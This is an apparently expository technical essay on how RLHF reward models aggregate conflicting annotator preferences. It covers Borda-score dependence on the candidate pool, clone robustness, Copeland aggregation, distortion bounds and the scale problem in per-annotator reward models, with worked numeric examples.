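Under range normalization, y4 reduced A's weight by stretching A's scale. In the pooled model, y4 reduces A's weight because it takes up some of the comparisons, and A's view of y1 and y2 has little effect on the results of those comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues also show that the result depends on how consistent the annotators are. With the original three responses equally frequent, halving every utility gap in the formula makes the annotators' choices more erratic and puts y2 first again. This fits the account of saturation, because B's larger gap counts for more when votes are less certain.

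### When no pool could change the order

The Borda margin between a and b is the average of P(a beats y) − P(b beats y) over opponents y, weighted by how often y appears in the pool. If a does better than b against every opponent, a stays ahead whatever the frequencies. If b does better against some opponents, b comes out ahead in a pool with enough of them. A developer with enough votes on each pair could check which case applies without knowing anyone's utilities.

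In the simplest case, everyone has the same utilities, and the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the rankings can also match when annotators differ. They assume that each annotator's utility for a response is the population average plus a personal deviation, and that the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The rankings then match under a mild further condition. They prove this for equally likely pairs, but they compare a and b against one other response at a time, so the result holds for other frequencies too.

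Preferences about style might come close to this, but group disagreements usually don't, because a person's deviations from the average are related across responses. Someone who likes one long answer more than average probably likes other long answers more too, and a political prompt may divide people over some responses and not others.

### Why more votes don't help

Shirali and colleagues stress that the learned ranking depends on the pool even with infinite data and full coverage of the responses. More votes only make the estimate of that pool's Borda score more precise. A second developer with the same annotators but a different pool could collect unlimited votes and still reach a different ranking.

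A developer also cannot recover the average utility from the same anonymous votes by using a better algorithm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations judging responses a and b, where a is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, half the people value b at 3 and half at −1. In the second, half value it at 1 and half at −3. Everyone votes for the response they value more, so both populations produce the same even split, although the average utility of b is 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

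Knowing which votes came from the same person would help if each person made enough comparisons. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a 2025 result that average utility cannot be recovered when each user makes only one comparison, and studies what repeated comparisons would add.

Shirali and colleagues note that identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO, uses the Borda score as its objective. Dependence on the candidate pool is therefore built into IPO's objective, whereas in DPO and reward modelling it is a by-product of fitting one set of scores to people who disagree.

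### A test on survey answers

To see whether this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center polls. In one, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided them into Republicans and Republican leaners (45%), Democrats and Democratic leaners (48%), and everyone else (7%).

The poll contains no pairwise comparisons, so the researchers inferred each group's utilities from its answers. They assumed that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. On this assumption, if twice as many people in a group choose one answer as another, the group would prefer it two to one in a direct comparison.

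When all options were equally frequent in the pool, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Moving a fifth of the probability in the pool from some options to others (a total variation distance of 0.2) changed which option had the highest Borda score.

The researchers chose this question because it shows the effect, so it is weak evidence of how common the effect is. In a wider test, they took 1,519 questions from 19 surveys and calculated the smallest change from an equal pool that would alter each question's Borda ranking while keeping every option in the pool. Such a change existed for 306 questions (20%), and it would alter the top option for 136 of them (about 9% of the total). For half of the 306 questions, a shift of less than 0.23 was enough to change the ranking.

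These figures partly overstate the risk, because the researchers looked for the most disruptive pool and an ordinary change would often have no effect. They also found that the Borda ranking agreed with average utility for most questions, possibly because the groups often gave similar answers. But the figures may also understate the risk, because dividing people into three political groups hides the disagreement within each group. A shift of 0.23 is also realistic, since a developer who replaced one of four equally used models could move the pool by up to 0.25.

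The main weakness of this test is that people were describing their own plans, not judging text. Someone who answers "not at all likely" isn't saying they want a chatbot to give that answer. The test shows that disagreements with the right structure exist in a real population but are a minority of cases. It doesn't measure how often they arise among sampled responses to a prompt.

### Does a majority rule escape the problem?

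In the running example, y2 wins a majority of votes against both y1 (50.2%) and y3 (52.0%). This makes y2 a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other one by majority. But the pooled model ranks y1 first once y3 exceeds 3.7% of the pool. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first.

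They answer that developers usually pay for only one judgement of each pair. They assume that every pair of responses to a prompt gets exactly one vote, from an annotator who may differ from pair to pair. Each response then wins either all or none of the votes in each of its pairings, so its Borda score is the number of pairings it wins. A response that wins every comparison has the highest score, and the reward model ranks it first. If the votes form a consistent ranking from best to worst, the model reproduces that ranking.

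Only one person votes on each pair, and that vote counts as the majority, so the theorem doesn't protect the preferences of most annotators. Suppose each of the three pairs in the running example goes to A or B at random. By the win rates above, y1 wins both of its comparisons in 29% of the resulting datasets, y2 in 26%, and y3 in 20%. In the remaining 25%, the votes form a cycle with no winner. The theorem therefore guarantees first place to y1 more often than to y2, although most votes in the whole population would favor y2 over either rival.

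The candidate pool affects the ranking again once there are many prompts. Averaged over the random choice of annotators, a response's share of wins is its win rate against the other responses to the prompt. A reward model that learns from thousands of similar prompts will tend to average the single votes in the same way, which moves it back towards the Borda ranking. The assumption that every pair appears once fixes how often each pair is compared, but not which responses are in the pool. With only y1 and y2 in the pool, y2 wins slightly more often, but once y3 is added, y1 has more wins on average than y2.

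Xiao and colleagues describe RLHF's agreement with these majority criteria as "largely incidental" and attribute it to the cost of paying several annotators to judge the same pair. For developers who collect several votes per pair, they propose replacing those votes with a single majority verdict before fitting the model. The fitted scores then rank each response by how many other responses it beats by majority, which is Copeland's rule in voting theory.

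This version removes the effect of frequency in the running example. Each pair counts once however often it appears, so y2 comes first whether y3 makes up 2% of the original pool or 90%. However, a bare majority counts as much as a unanimous one, so close contests take many votes to settle. By a standard calculation, the developer would need about 150,000 votes on y1 against y2 to have a 95% chance of finding the right majority.

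When there is no Condorcet winner, the ranking under Copeland's rule can still depend on which responses are in the pool. Suppose a majority of annotators prefers a to b, a majority prefers b to c, and a majority prefers c to a. Each response has one win, so all three tie. If the developer adds a fourth response that beats a and c but loses to b, then b has two wins and a still has one. The model now ranks b above a, although most annotators prefer a to b and nobody has changed their vote.

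## Duplicate responses and unequal pair frequencies

A developer who samples several responses to a prompt often gets the same answer more than once in slightly different words. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) attribute this to language models putting most of the probability for a given prompt on a few kinds of answer. Samples of one kind differ mainly in phrasing, order or length. The number of versions of an answer in the candidate pool therefore depends on sampling and filtering as much as on what annotators think. But each version accounts for some of the comparisons, so by the Borda result it can change how much each group of annotators counts.

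### Robustness to approximate clones

Voting theorists call near-identical candidates clones. Nicolaus Tideman's 1987 definition counts candidates as clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing one never changes the winner, except perhaps from one clone to another. The Borda count is not independent of clones.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted the idea to reward models. They treat each response as a point in space, for example by using an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. They assume that annotators' utilities change only gradually with distance, so each annotator values two very close responses almost equally. A fitting method is robust to approximate clones if, for any pool of responses and any tolerance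 δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ and gives the new response a score within δ of its neighbor's.

This is stricter than Tideman's condition because it protects every score, not just the winner. It applies only when the vote shares in the data match those in the population. With too few votes, the developer could still learn something about the annotators from extra comparisons involving a near-duplicate.

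Procaccia and colleagues show that the standard fit, with a small penalty on squared scores, is not robust. Their example has three groups and three responses, with these utilities in the unit of the Bradley–Terry formula:

| Share of annotators | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Response a beats b with 64% of the votes, b beats c with 64%, and c beats a with 55%. If the three are equally frequent, the Borda scores are 0.53 for a, 0.50 for b and 0.47 for c. Adding an exact copy of c changes them to 0.51 for a, 0.53 for b and 0.48 for each version of c, so b overtakes a and c stays last. The copy helps b because b usually beats c and a usually loses to it.

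Under the weight formula from the previous section, every annotator has the same weight per unit of utility on the choice between a and b when the pool contains only the original three responses. After c is copied, each member of the third group has a third more weight than each annotator in the other groups, because the third group ranks c between b and a. The second group loses influence through saturation, because c is its favorite and nearly always gets its votes. Response a loses first place even though it has the highest average utility, 2.5 against 2.3 for b. This happens once c and its copies make up more than 42% of the pool.

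Exact copies are easy to handle because the developer can merge their votes before fitting. Approximate clones are more likely than exact copies in generated text, and Procaccia and colleagues argue that no such preprocessing would make the standard fit robust to them.

### The "Describe Paris" study

Procaccia and colleagues then tested whether the reversal still occurs with real text and a neural network. They used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the responses and act as the annotators. For each comparison, they drew two topics at random from food, art and romance, and had the model write a brief description of Paris focused on each topic. They then drew one of three annotator types and told the model to choose between the descriptions as that person would.

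| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

For a second dataset, they added a fourth topic, restaurants, without changing the annotators. This raised the share of descriptions about eating from a third to a half. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. They trained a small network on embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results of 20 training runs.

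Descriptions focused on romance had the highest average score in the original dataset. After restaurants were added, descriptions focused on art had the highest average. This change benefited the people who really like art and hurt the 70% who prefer romance to art, including those who really like food.

The annotator types have the same shares and rankings as the three groups in the proof, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. The study therefore confirms that the reversal the researchers had already worked out occurs even with near-duplicates instead of exact copies, and with a separate pair of texts for every vote. This is a useful check on the theory, but the data weren't ordinary. The same model generated the texts and the votes, the simulated people had unusually clear-cut tastes, and there was only one prompt. Procaccia and colleagues say that the study doesn't show how common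 clones are in practice, that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may mix topics, and that the effect depends on the annotators.

### Weighting responses by the space around them

Their remedy gives less weight to responses in crowded parts of the space. A response's weight w is the fraction of the whole response space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool. The fit then maximizes

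Σ_x Σ_y w(x)·w(y)·P(x beats y)·log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

minus a penalty on the squared scores, which also carries the weights.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with a square with sides of length 1. Three responses are at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Boundaries halfway between neighboring responses divide the square into regions, forming a Voronoi diagram, and each response's weight is the area of its region. They then add a fourth response at (0.9, 1), a near-duplicate of the one at (1, 1).

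| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | none | 0.395 |

Adding the near-duplicate raises the weight from 0.375 for the original alone to 0.42 for the two responses combined. If every response counted equally, the weight would rise from a third to a half. The added response has nearly all of the combined weight because it lies between the original and most of the square.

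The weighted fit ranks responses by their win rate against opponents drawn according to w. It is still a Borda ranking, but the opponents are spread evenly over the response space instead of following the frequencies that the developer happened to sample. Because the penalty is weighted too, each response's own weight cancels in its fitting equation, so the penalty can't disturb the ranking as it could in an ordinary fit to unequal frequencies. If the pool already covers the space evenly, the weighted and standard fits are the same.

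Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones. Their bound on how far a score can move grows with the square root of the distance between the near-duplicates, and it is looser when some response in the pool has a very small weight. In the Paris study, adding restaurants barely changed the three topics' average scores under the weighted fit.

The method requires defining the whole response space. For Paris, the researchers used a cube in a space with 1,500 dimensions and estimated the weights by checking which response was nearest to each of 100,000 random points. They acknowledge that much of this cube may not correspond to any reasonable answer. When they repeated the analysis with a region closer to the actual responses, romance still came first in both datasets.

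Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, distance measure and response space. The developer no longer has to find the duplicates but must specify which responses count as close. An embedding could easily get this wrong. For example, it might place two pieces of medical advice that differ only in the dose close together, although annotators would value them very differently.

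The proof assumes many votes on every pair of responses, but developers typically show each response only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest first grouping similar responses into clusters and treating each cluster as one response. Some clusters could still be near-duplicates of others.

Even a perfect version of this method would not guarantee annotators equal weight. In the example with a, b and c, removing the copy restores equal weight per unit of utility only because of the utilities chosen there. An evenly covered response space can still contain many responses that one group ranks between a and b, and few that another group does. The method is useful because it protects the result from accidental repetition, but anyone using it still has to justify covering the response space evenly.

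### When one response dominates the comparisons

Adding many copies of a response has the same effect on the Borda ranking as showing the original more often. Gölz and colleagues use an extreme case of this to show how badly RLHF can do. They measure a method's performance by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They put everyone's utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1 and multiply them by a number β in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the largest possible utility gap in the formula is β. If annotators comparing the best and worst possible responses choose the worst one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

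The damage is limited if the developer draws both responses in each pair independently and the tuned model can produce any of them. The average win rate in the pool is one half, so the top-scoring response must win at least half its comparisons, and its average utility can't be far below the pool's. Gölz and colleagues prove that under these conditions distortion is at most about β²/4 for large β, or 5.5 when β is 4.6. In some cases distortion comes close to β.

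There is no such limit when the tuned model has to stay close to its starting point. The following version of their construction uses β = 5 and measures utilities in the Bradley–Terry unit.

| Share of annotators | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 6% | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The average utility is 0.94 for a, 0.32 for b and 4.7 for c. When a is compared with b, a gets 69% of the votes. Both usually lose to c, but b wins 6.9% of its comparisons with c and a wins only 4.8%. If c makes up more than 90% of the pool, the comparisons with c outweigh those between a and b, and b gets a higher score than a.

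The majority loses because of saturation. Its members choose c over a 98.2% of the time and c over b 99.3% of the time, so comparisons with c barely reflect their preference for a over b. The minority values c exactly as much as a, so its comparisons between b and c show its preference for b over a as clearly as direct comparisons would. Per unit of utility, a majority member has 2.3 times the weight of a minority member in direct comparisons between a and b, but a minority member has almost nine times the weight of a majority member when c is the opponent.

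This would do no harm if the tuned model could produce c, which has both the highest score and the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues therefore assume a starting model that almost never writes c and splits its responses evenly between a and b. They also limit how far tuning can move the model's probabilities, so the model can switch entirely to a or to b but cannot make c common. Tuning moves it to b, whose average utility is a third of a's.

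The ratio grows exponentially with β. It reaches about 220 when β is 10 and the size of the minority is set by the researchers' formula. But c must then make up more than 99.9% of the pool, and the minority is less than one annotator in 2,000.

The starting model must also produce c extremely rarely. If it wrote c 1% of the time, a limit that lets it move from an even split between a and b to always writing b would also let it write c up to 28% of the time. Writing c that often would give a higher average utility than any mixture of a and b. The construction therefore needs a pool full of responses that the starting model almost never writes. Pools drawn from other models, such as those behind HelpSteer3 and Olmo 3, could differ from the starting model in this way, but probably not to this degree. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large distortion can be when the comparisons come from the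 starting model itself.

### Pairs that are not drawn independently

Two datasets can contain every response equally often and still pair them differently. If ν(x, y) is the frequency of the pair x and y, the fitting equation for each response x becomes

Σ_y ν(x, y)·σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ_y ν(x, y)·P(x beats y).

Each response now has its own set of opponents, so the proof of the Borda ranking no longer applies.

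In the running example, this can change the winner. A values y1, y2 and y3 at 6, 1 and 4, and B values them at 3, 9 and 4. Both value another response, y5, at 2. Suppose the developer shows four pairs equally often, with each response in two of them. The gaps below are original calculations from the equation above.

| Pairs shown | Top response | Gap between y1 and y2 |
|---|---|---|
| y1–y2, y2–y3, y3–y5, y5–y1 | y2 | 0.05 in favor of y2 |
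| y1–y3, y3–y2, y2–y5, y5–y1 | y1 | 0.64 in favor of y1 |

The first dataset has no comparisons between y2 and y5, so it includes annotator A's strong preference for y1 over y5 but not A's slight preference for y5 over y2. Because y3 also beats y5 easily, the model accounts for y1's strong results against y5 by giving y5 a low score. The second dataset also compares y2 with y5, and y2 does much worse against y5 than y1 does, which supports A's preference for y1 over y2.

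Pairing can do far more damage than this. Gölz and colleagues construct a chain of responses judged by three groups of equal size, who all value the first response equally. To create each new response, they cut to zero the utility of the group that values the current one most, and raise the utility of each other group by slightly less than half of what that group lost. Each new response wins a narrow majority over the previous one because two of the three groups prefer it, but its average utility is lower.

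Suppose nearly all comparisons are between neighbors in the chain. Each response beats the one before it, so the fitted scores rise along the chain, even though average utility falls towards zero. In a long enough chain, the top-scoring response can be worse than the first by any factor, so distortion has no upper limit, even if the tuned model can produce any response.

At each step, the group that was best off loses the most, and the loss moves from group to group until everyone is worse off. When β is 5, the first response is worth 1.67 to each group, and the twelfth is worth 0.76, 0 and 1.55 to the three groups. All three prefer the first, and it would win 69% of the votes in a direct comparison, but the twelfth has a higher score. Average utility falls slowly, however, taking more than 200 responses to reach a tenth of its starting value, and each narrow majority depends on carefully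 chosen utilities. Independent draws would prevent the failure because annotators would also compare the ends of the chain.

### Adaptive sampling and filters

Chatbot Arena, which also uses Bradley–Terry scores, is the clearest real example of unequal pair frequencies. Gölz and colleagues note that it oversamples new and highly ranked models. They warn that its ranking depends heavily on which models are compared, and that for some pairings the top model could be worse for the average user than another model by an arbitrarily large factor.

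Concentrating votes on models of similar strength resembles comparing neighbors in a chain, but the unlimited case arises only if these comparisons make up almost all of the votes and users' preferences rotate in the right way. Gölz and colleagues don't estimate the effect from actual Arena votes, and they list systematic bias from adaptive sampling as an open question. The site could offset unequal frequencies by giving more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs. The warning is a good reason to check whether the ranking changes when pairs are sampled in other ways, but it isn't evidence that the current order is wrong.

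Active learning has a similar effect in reward modelling. It chooses which pairs annotators judge next, often those where the current model is least certain. A pooled score gap near zero can reflect either indifference or strong disagreement, so choosing such pairs would collect more votes where annotators disagree, but also many where they are indifferent.

Some filters make the same kind of choice after annotators have voted. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) used a preference-tuned model to score the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, then kept the 10% of pairs in which the chosen response had the smallest lead. In DPO, a pair with a large lead barely changes the model being trained, so they expected the closer pairs to teach it more. They report that models trained on the selected pairs beat models trained on the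 full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases.

The filter ranks leads by their signed value, so pairs in which the rejected response scored higher come first. Qi and colleagues call these negative leads undesirable, but their method gives them priority. This could drastically change the weight of each group. In the earlier example of two equal-sized groups, the first favors a by 5 and the second favors b by 1, and the pooled gap is 0.54 in favor of a. If the scoring model has learned this gap, every vote for a has a lead of 0.54 and every vote for b has a lead of −0.54. A cutoff at zero would discard all the votes for a, and the second group would supply 99% of the remaining votes, up from half. This is an inference from how the filter works; Qi and colleagues did not measure this effect on groups.

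Filters that keep only large gaps tend to do the opposite. LLM-jp-4's developers, for example, required a gap of at least 2 points between a judge model's ratings. Suppose a developer similarly requires a gap of at least 1 between a pooled reward model's scores. This filter would keep a pair on which everyone mildly agrees, with a utility gap of 1. It would drop a pair on which two equal groups strongly disagree, with gaps of 3 in opposite directions, because the pooled gap is zero.

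If the groups' shares were 70% and 30%, the pooled gap would be 0.76 and the filter would still drop the pair. At 80% and 20%, the gap would be 1.22 and the pair would stay. The filter would therefore keep only the disagreements in which one side heavily outnumbers the other. The reward model's scores for the dropped pairs would have to be based on the pairs that remained, so neither group's votes on the dropped pairs would count directly. This effect is also an inference, and its size would depend on how many contested pairs the filter drops and what they have in common with the remaining pairs.

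## Where the scale comes from when each annotator gets a separate reward model

A pluralistic reward model keeps a separate reward function for each annotator or group instead of fitting one to everyone's votes. If a developer adds these functions with fixed weights, the margin between two responses no longer depends directly on which other responses are in the candidate pool. But the sum makes sense only if a point of annotator A's reward is worth as much as a point of annotator B's, and A's votes don't compare A's rewards with B's.

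### What one annotator's choices reveal

Suppose annotator i has a utility u_i for each response but chooses somewhat erratically. A common extension of the Bradley–Terry formula adds a rationality parameter β_i for how closely the annotator's choices follow their utilities:

P_i(a preferred to b) = σ(β_i·[u_i(a) − u_i(b)]).

At β_i = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and at high β_i they almost always pick the response they value more. The vote probabilities depend only on the product of β_i and the utility gap. Halving all their utilities and doubling β_i would leave every probability unchanged, so a separate Bradley–Terry model for this annotator estimates β_i·[u_i(a) − u_i(b)], not the utility gap alone.

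Suppose one annotator prefers a to b by a utility gap of 2, and another prefers b to a by the same gap. The first has a β of 1 and picks a 88% of the time. The second is less consistent, with a β of 0.5, and picks b 73% of the time. The fitted reward gaps are 2 and 1, so their sum favors a by 1, even though the two utilities cancel out. Adding up fitted rewards therefore weights each annotator in proportion to β_i, so more consistent annotators count for more.

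This would be reasonable if people hesitated only when their preferences were mild, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often hesitate for other reasons. The researchers accept that someone who picks option a in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth learning. But the same votes could come from someone who has no opinion or who responds to the wording or order of the options, and models of this kind can't distinguish these cases. A person may also waver because the question matters to them and the considerations conflict.

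Ghafouri and colleagues also found that, in two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Adding up individual rewards reduces the influence of hesitant annotators without removing them, so its effect would probably be smaller. It would also be harder to notice, because nobody has decided to exclude anyone.

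### Scale and taste in studies of consumer choice

Researchers who study how people choose products and journeys have faced this problem for decades. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, pointed out that the scale of utility in a logit model, such as Bradley–Terry, is inversely related to the variance of the errors in people's choices. Two datasets can therefore yield coefficients of different sizes even if the same utilities produced both. Swait and Louviere proposed a test that allows for a difference in scale before comparing the coefficients.

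Hess and Rose apply the point to differences between individuals in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* If two travelers have the same tastes but one chooses less consistently, all of that traveler's coefficients, such as those for time and cost, are smaller by the same factor. If their tastes differ, the ratio between the coefficients differs too. An analyst can estimate these ratios, but can estimate each coefficient only as the product of scale and taste.

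Not everyone accepted this. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) introduced a model with a separate random scale for each person and compared it with simpler models on ten datasets. Hess and Rose reply that such models are ordinary models written differently, and that any improvement in fit comes from more flexible distributions of coefficients. *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models* (Hess and Train, 2017) likewise describes the model as a restricted form of mixed logit, the standard model in which coefficients vary from person to person.

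We can infer from annotator A's votes that A's reward gap between y1 and y2 is two and a half times the gap between y1 and y3. But we can't use votes to compare either gap with B's, just as we couldn't use choices between gambles, unless we assume that everyone is equally consistent.

Even the ratios depend on assuming that an annotator is equally consistent on every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) drops this assumption. If an annotator's votes imply a gap of 2 between a and b and a gap of 1 between b and c, the true gaps could still be equal, provided the annotator gave the first pair twice as much attention. If each pair can also have its own default answer, which the annotator tends to give without thinking, any set of rewards fits the votes. The paper concludes that a larger network, a Bayesian prior or more votes of the same kind can't solve this without restrictions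 that distinguish reward from attention and defaults.

Additional data could help separate scale from taste. Hess and Rose think this should be possible when another part of the model, such as a set of measurement equations, also contains the scale. Another option is to measure tastes in money. Dividing a traveler's time coefficient by their cost coefficient cancels out the scale and gives the amount they would pay to save an hour.

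*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies comparisons between allocations that come with payments. When β_i is unknown, the mechanism estimates an agent's cost parameters multiplied by β_i. Since β_i also multiplies the known payment differences, one could in principle estimate it from the agent's sensitivity to payments. However, developers pay annotators for their time, whichever response they choose. Measuring preferences in dollars would also tend to give richer annotators more weight, because a dollar means less to them.

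Asking for ratings instead of choices replaces one scale problem with another. *PEBS* (2026) observes that some raters use only part of a 0–100 scale, others stretch their scores across it, and their baselines differ. It estimates a shift and a stretch for each rater, and pulls uncertain estimates towards those of the group. A rater's stretched scores might reflect strong feelings or only a habit of using extreme numbers.

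### Rationality parameters with a shared reward

Several methods do estimate β_i for each annotator. They manage this by assuming that everyone has the same reward function and differs only in how reliably they follow it:

P_i(a preferred to b) = σ(β_i·[r(a) − r(b)]).

If one annotator picks response a 88% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time, the first must have twice the β of the second, because the reward gap is the same for both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cites several studies that use such a parameter to measure reliability or expertise. It notes that one number per annotator, fixed across all contexts, is a limited summary of how annotators differ.

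*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) estimates the shared reward and the annotators' rationality by updating each in turn. It treats rationality as a function of other variables instead of a random quantity, so Hess and Rose's criticism doesn't directly apply. But Hess and Rose warn that in models of this kind, unmodeled differences in taste can show up as differences in scale. For example, if older annotators preferred more formal answers than the rest, a model with age as a variable might estimate lower rationality for them.

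A shared reward works badly when annotators disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators favor response a by 2 and 30% favor response b by 2. If β_i can't be negative, the best fit sets it to zero for the minority, which treats their votes as random and removes their effect on the reward.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) uses a trust parameter that can be negative, to correct experts whose feedback is systematically reversed. Under this model, the minority's votes for b would count as evidence for a, which is right if they are saboteurs but a mistake if they sincerely prefer b. The votes don't determine which group is reversed, because changing the sign of every trust parameter and every reward gap leaves all the probabilities the same, so the developer has to add an assumption, for instance that most annotators are trustworthy.

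### How the comparisons shape the estimate

Individual reward models need data on each individual, and most annotators supply little. Suppose an annotator compares a with b n times and always picks a. The log-likelihood, n·log σ(d), keeps rising with the estimated gap d, so the best estimate is infinite. Developers avoid this with a penalty on large rewards, or by stopping training early. With a penalty of d²/2, the estimate is where the pull of the votes equals the pull of the penalty:

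n·σ(−d) = d.

The solution depends heavily on the number of comparisons.

| Comparisons, all won by a | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 3.36 |

The low estimate after one vote is sensibly cautious for this annotator alone. But if the developer adds up individual rewards, an annotator with 100 comparisons moves the total more than eight times as far as one with a single comparison, even if their utilities are identical. Giving each annotator's reward function equal weight in the sum doesn't correct this.

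A single mistaken choice also changes the estimate a lot. If the annotator picks b once in ten comparisons, the estimate falls from infinity to 2.2 without the penalty and from 1.63 to 1.24 with it.

Strong preferences are harder to measure because the votes are more predictable. The Fisher information in a comparison, which determines how precisely the gap d can be estimated, is σ(d)·(1 − σ(d)). This is 0.197 at a true gap of 1 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6, about 80 times less. An annotator with a true gap of 6 has a 98% chance of picking the same response ten times in a row, and one with a gap of 3 has a 62% chance, so ten comparisons will often produce the same record for both.

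The estimate also depends on which responses the annotator sees. Suppose the developer adds a third response, c, which the annotator ranks between a and b, and splits the ten comparisons so that the annotator picks a over c five times and c over b five times. With the same penalty on each of the two gaps, the estimated gap between a and b is about 2.4, compared with 1.6 from ten direct comparisons. In a pooled model, responses that an annotator ranks between a and b increase that annotator's weight. They have a similar effect here, but for a different reason, which is that two moderate gaps are easier to establish than one large gap.

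More votes help when each annotator has a separate reward model, unlike in a pooled model. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes an annotator correctly, unlimited votes will determine β_i times each utility gap, whichever pairs the developer shows, as long as those pairs connect all the responses. The practical obstacle is the amount of data. Users in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, have only 5.7 conversations each on average (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*).

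### Variational preference learning

Pluralistic designs deal with sparse data by sharing information between annotators, but they differ in where they set the scale. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains an encoder network that turns a few of a user's comparisons into a short list of numbers describing their preferences. A shared reward network takes this list and a response and returns that user's score for the response.

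The researchers found that the scores had vastly different scales for different users, which made it harder to train one system for everyone and to identify where users disagreed. As an example, they note that scores of 100 and 50 fit a user's votes exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0. Both pairs have a gap of 50, so the example shows that the votes don't fix a zero point, rather than that scales differ. The differences in scale probably came from how consistent the users' votes were and how much data the model had on each kind of user.

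One solution is to replace a response's raw score with the probability that the user would prefer it to another response drawn from the data. This puts every user's scores between 0 and 1, and it improved performance in simulated control tasks where users wanted different things.

This new score is the annotator's own Borda score. If the individual models are accurate and opponents appear as often as they do in the candidate pool, averaging this score over annotators gives the Borda score of the whole population, which determines the ranking in a pooled reward model. A developer could therefore build a separate reward model for each annotator, rescale and average the scores in this way, and end up with the pooled ranking.

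This problem arises only if someone averages the scores to produce one model for everyone. Poddar and colleagues instead adapt the output to each user, and under the Bradley–Terry formula, a user's Borda ranking puts responses in the same order as their utilities.

### Bounded rewards and a family of averages

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, learn shared features of responses and give each annotator a vector of coefficients for them. They cap the vector's length at a constant B, which keeps the rewards finite but doesn't equalize their scale across annotators. If the features are held fixed and some set of coefficients fits an annotator's choices perfectly, that annotator's vector reaches length B, because lengthening it improves the fit. The developer's choice of B then sets that annotator's scale, while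 hesitant annotators' vectors stay shorter.

To combine the N individual rewards, Park and colleagues use a family of rules with a parameter α:

R(y) = (1/α)·log[(1/N)·Σ_i exp(α·r_i(y))].

At α = 0, R is by definition the ordinary average of the individual rewards. Very negative values of α bring R close to the lowest individual reward, and very large values bring it close to the highest. Differentiating the formula shows that a small change in annotator i's reward has an effect on R proportional to exp(α·r_i(y)). At α = −1, an annotator who scores a response one point lower than another does therefore has 2.7 times as much weight for that response.

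The zero point of each annotator's reward scale therefore matters. Adding the same number to everyone's rewards doesn't change the ranking. But an annotator's votes don't determine their zero point, so one person's scores could all be a point higher without any difference in their votes. At α = −1, that would reduce their weight relative to everyone else's by a factor of 2.7. Park and colleagues also measure the combined reward relative to a reference distribution of outputs, but they subtract the reference value after combining the rewards, so this doesn't align the individual zero points.

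They mention an alternative, due to John Nash, that ranks outcomes by multiplying together each person's gain over their own worst outcome. This ranking doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of anyone's scale, but it does depend on which responses are in the pool. When the pool is y1, y2 and y3, the products of A's and B's gains are 0, 0 and 3, so y3 wins. Adding y4, which becomes A's worst response, changes these products to 0, 30 and 8, so y2 wins.

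### Why the worst-off group needs a common zero

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use the extreme case in which only the worst-off group counts. They sort annotators into clusters by alternately assigning each person to the cluster whose reward model best predicts their votes and refitting each cluster's Bradley–Terry model to its members' votes. They then tune the language model in rounds. In each round they find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current model and adjust the model to raise that group's reward.

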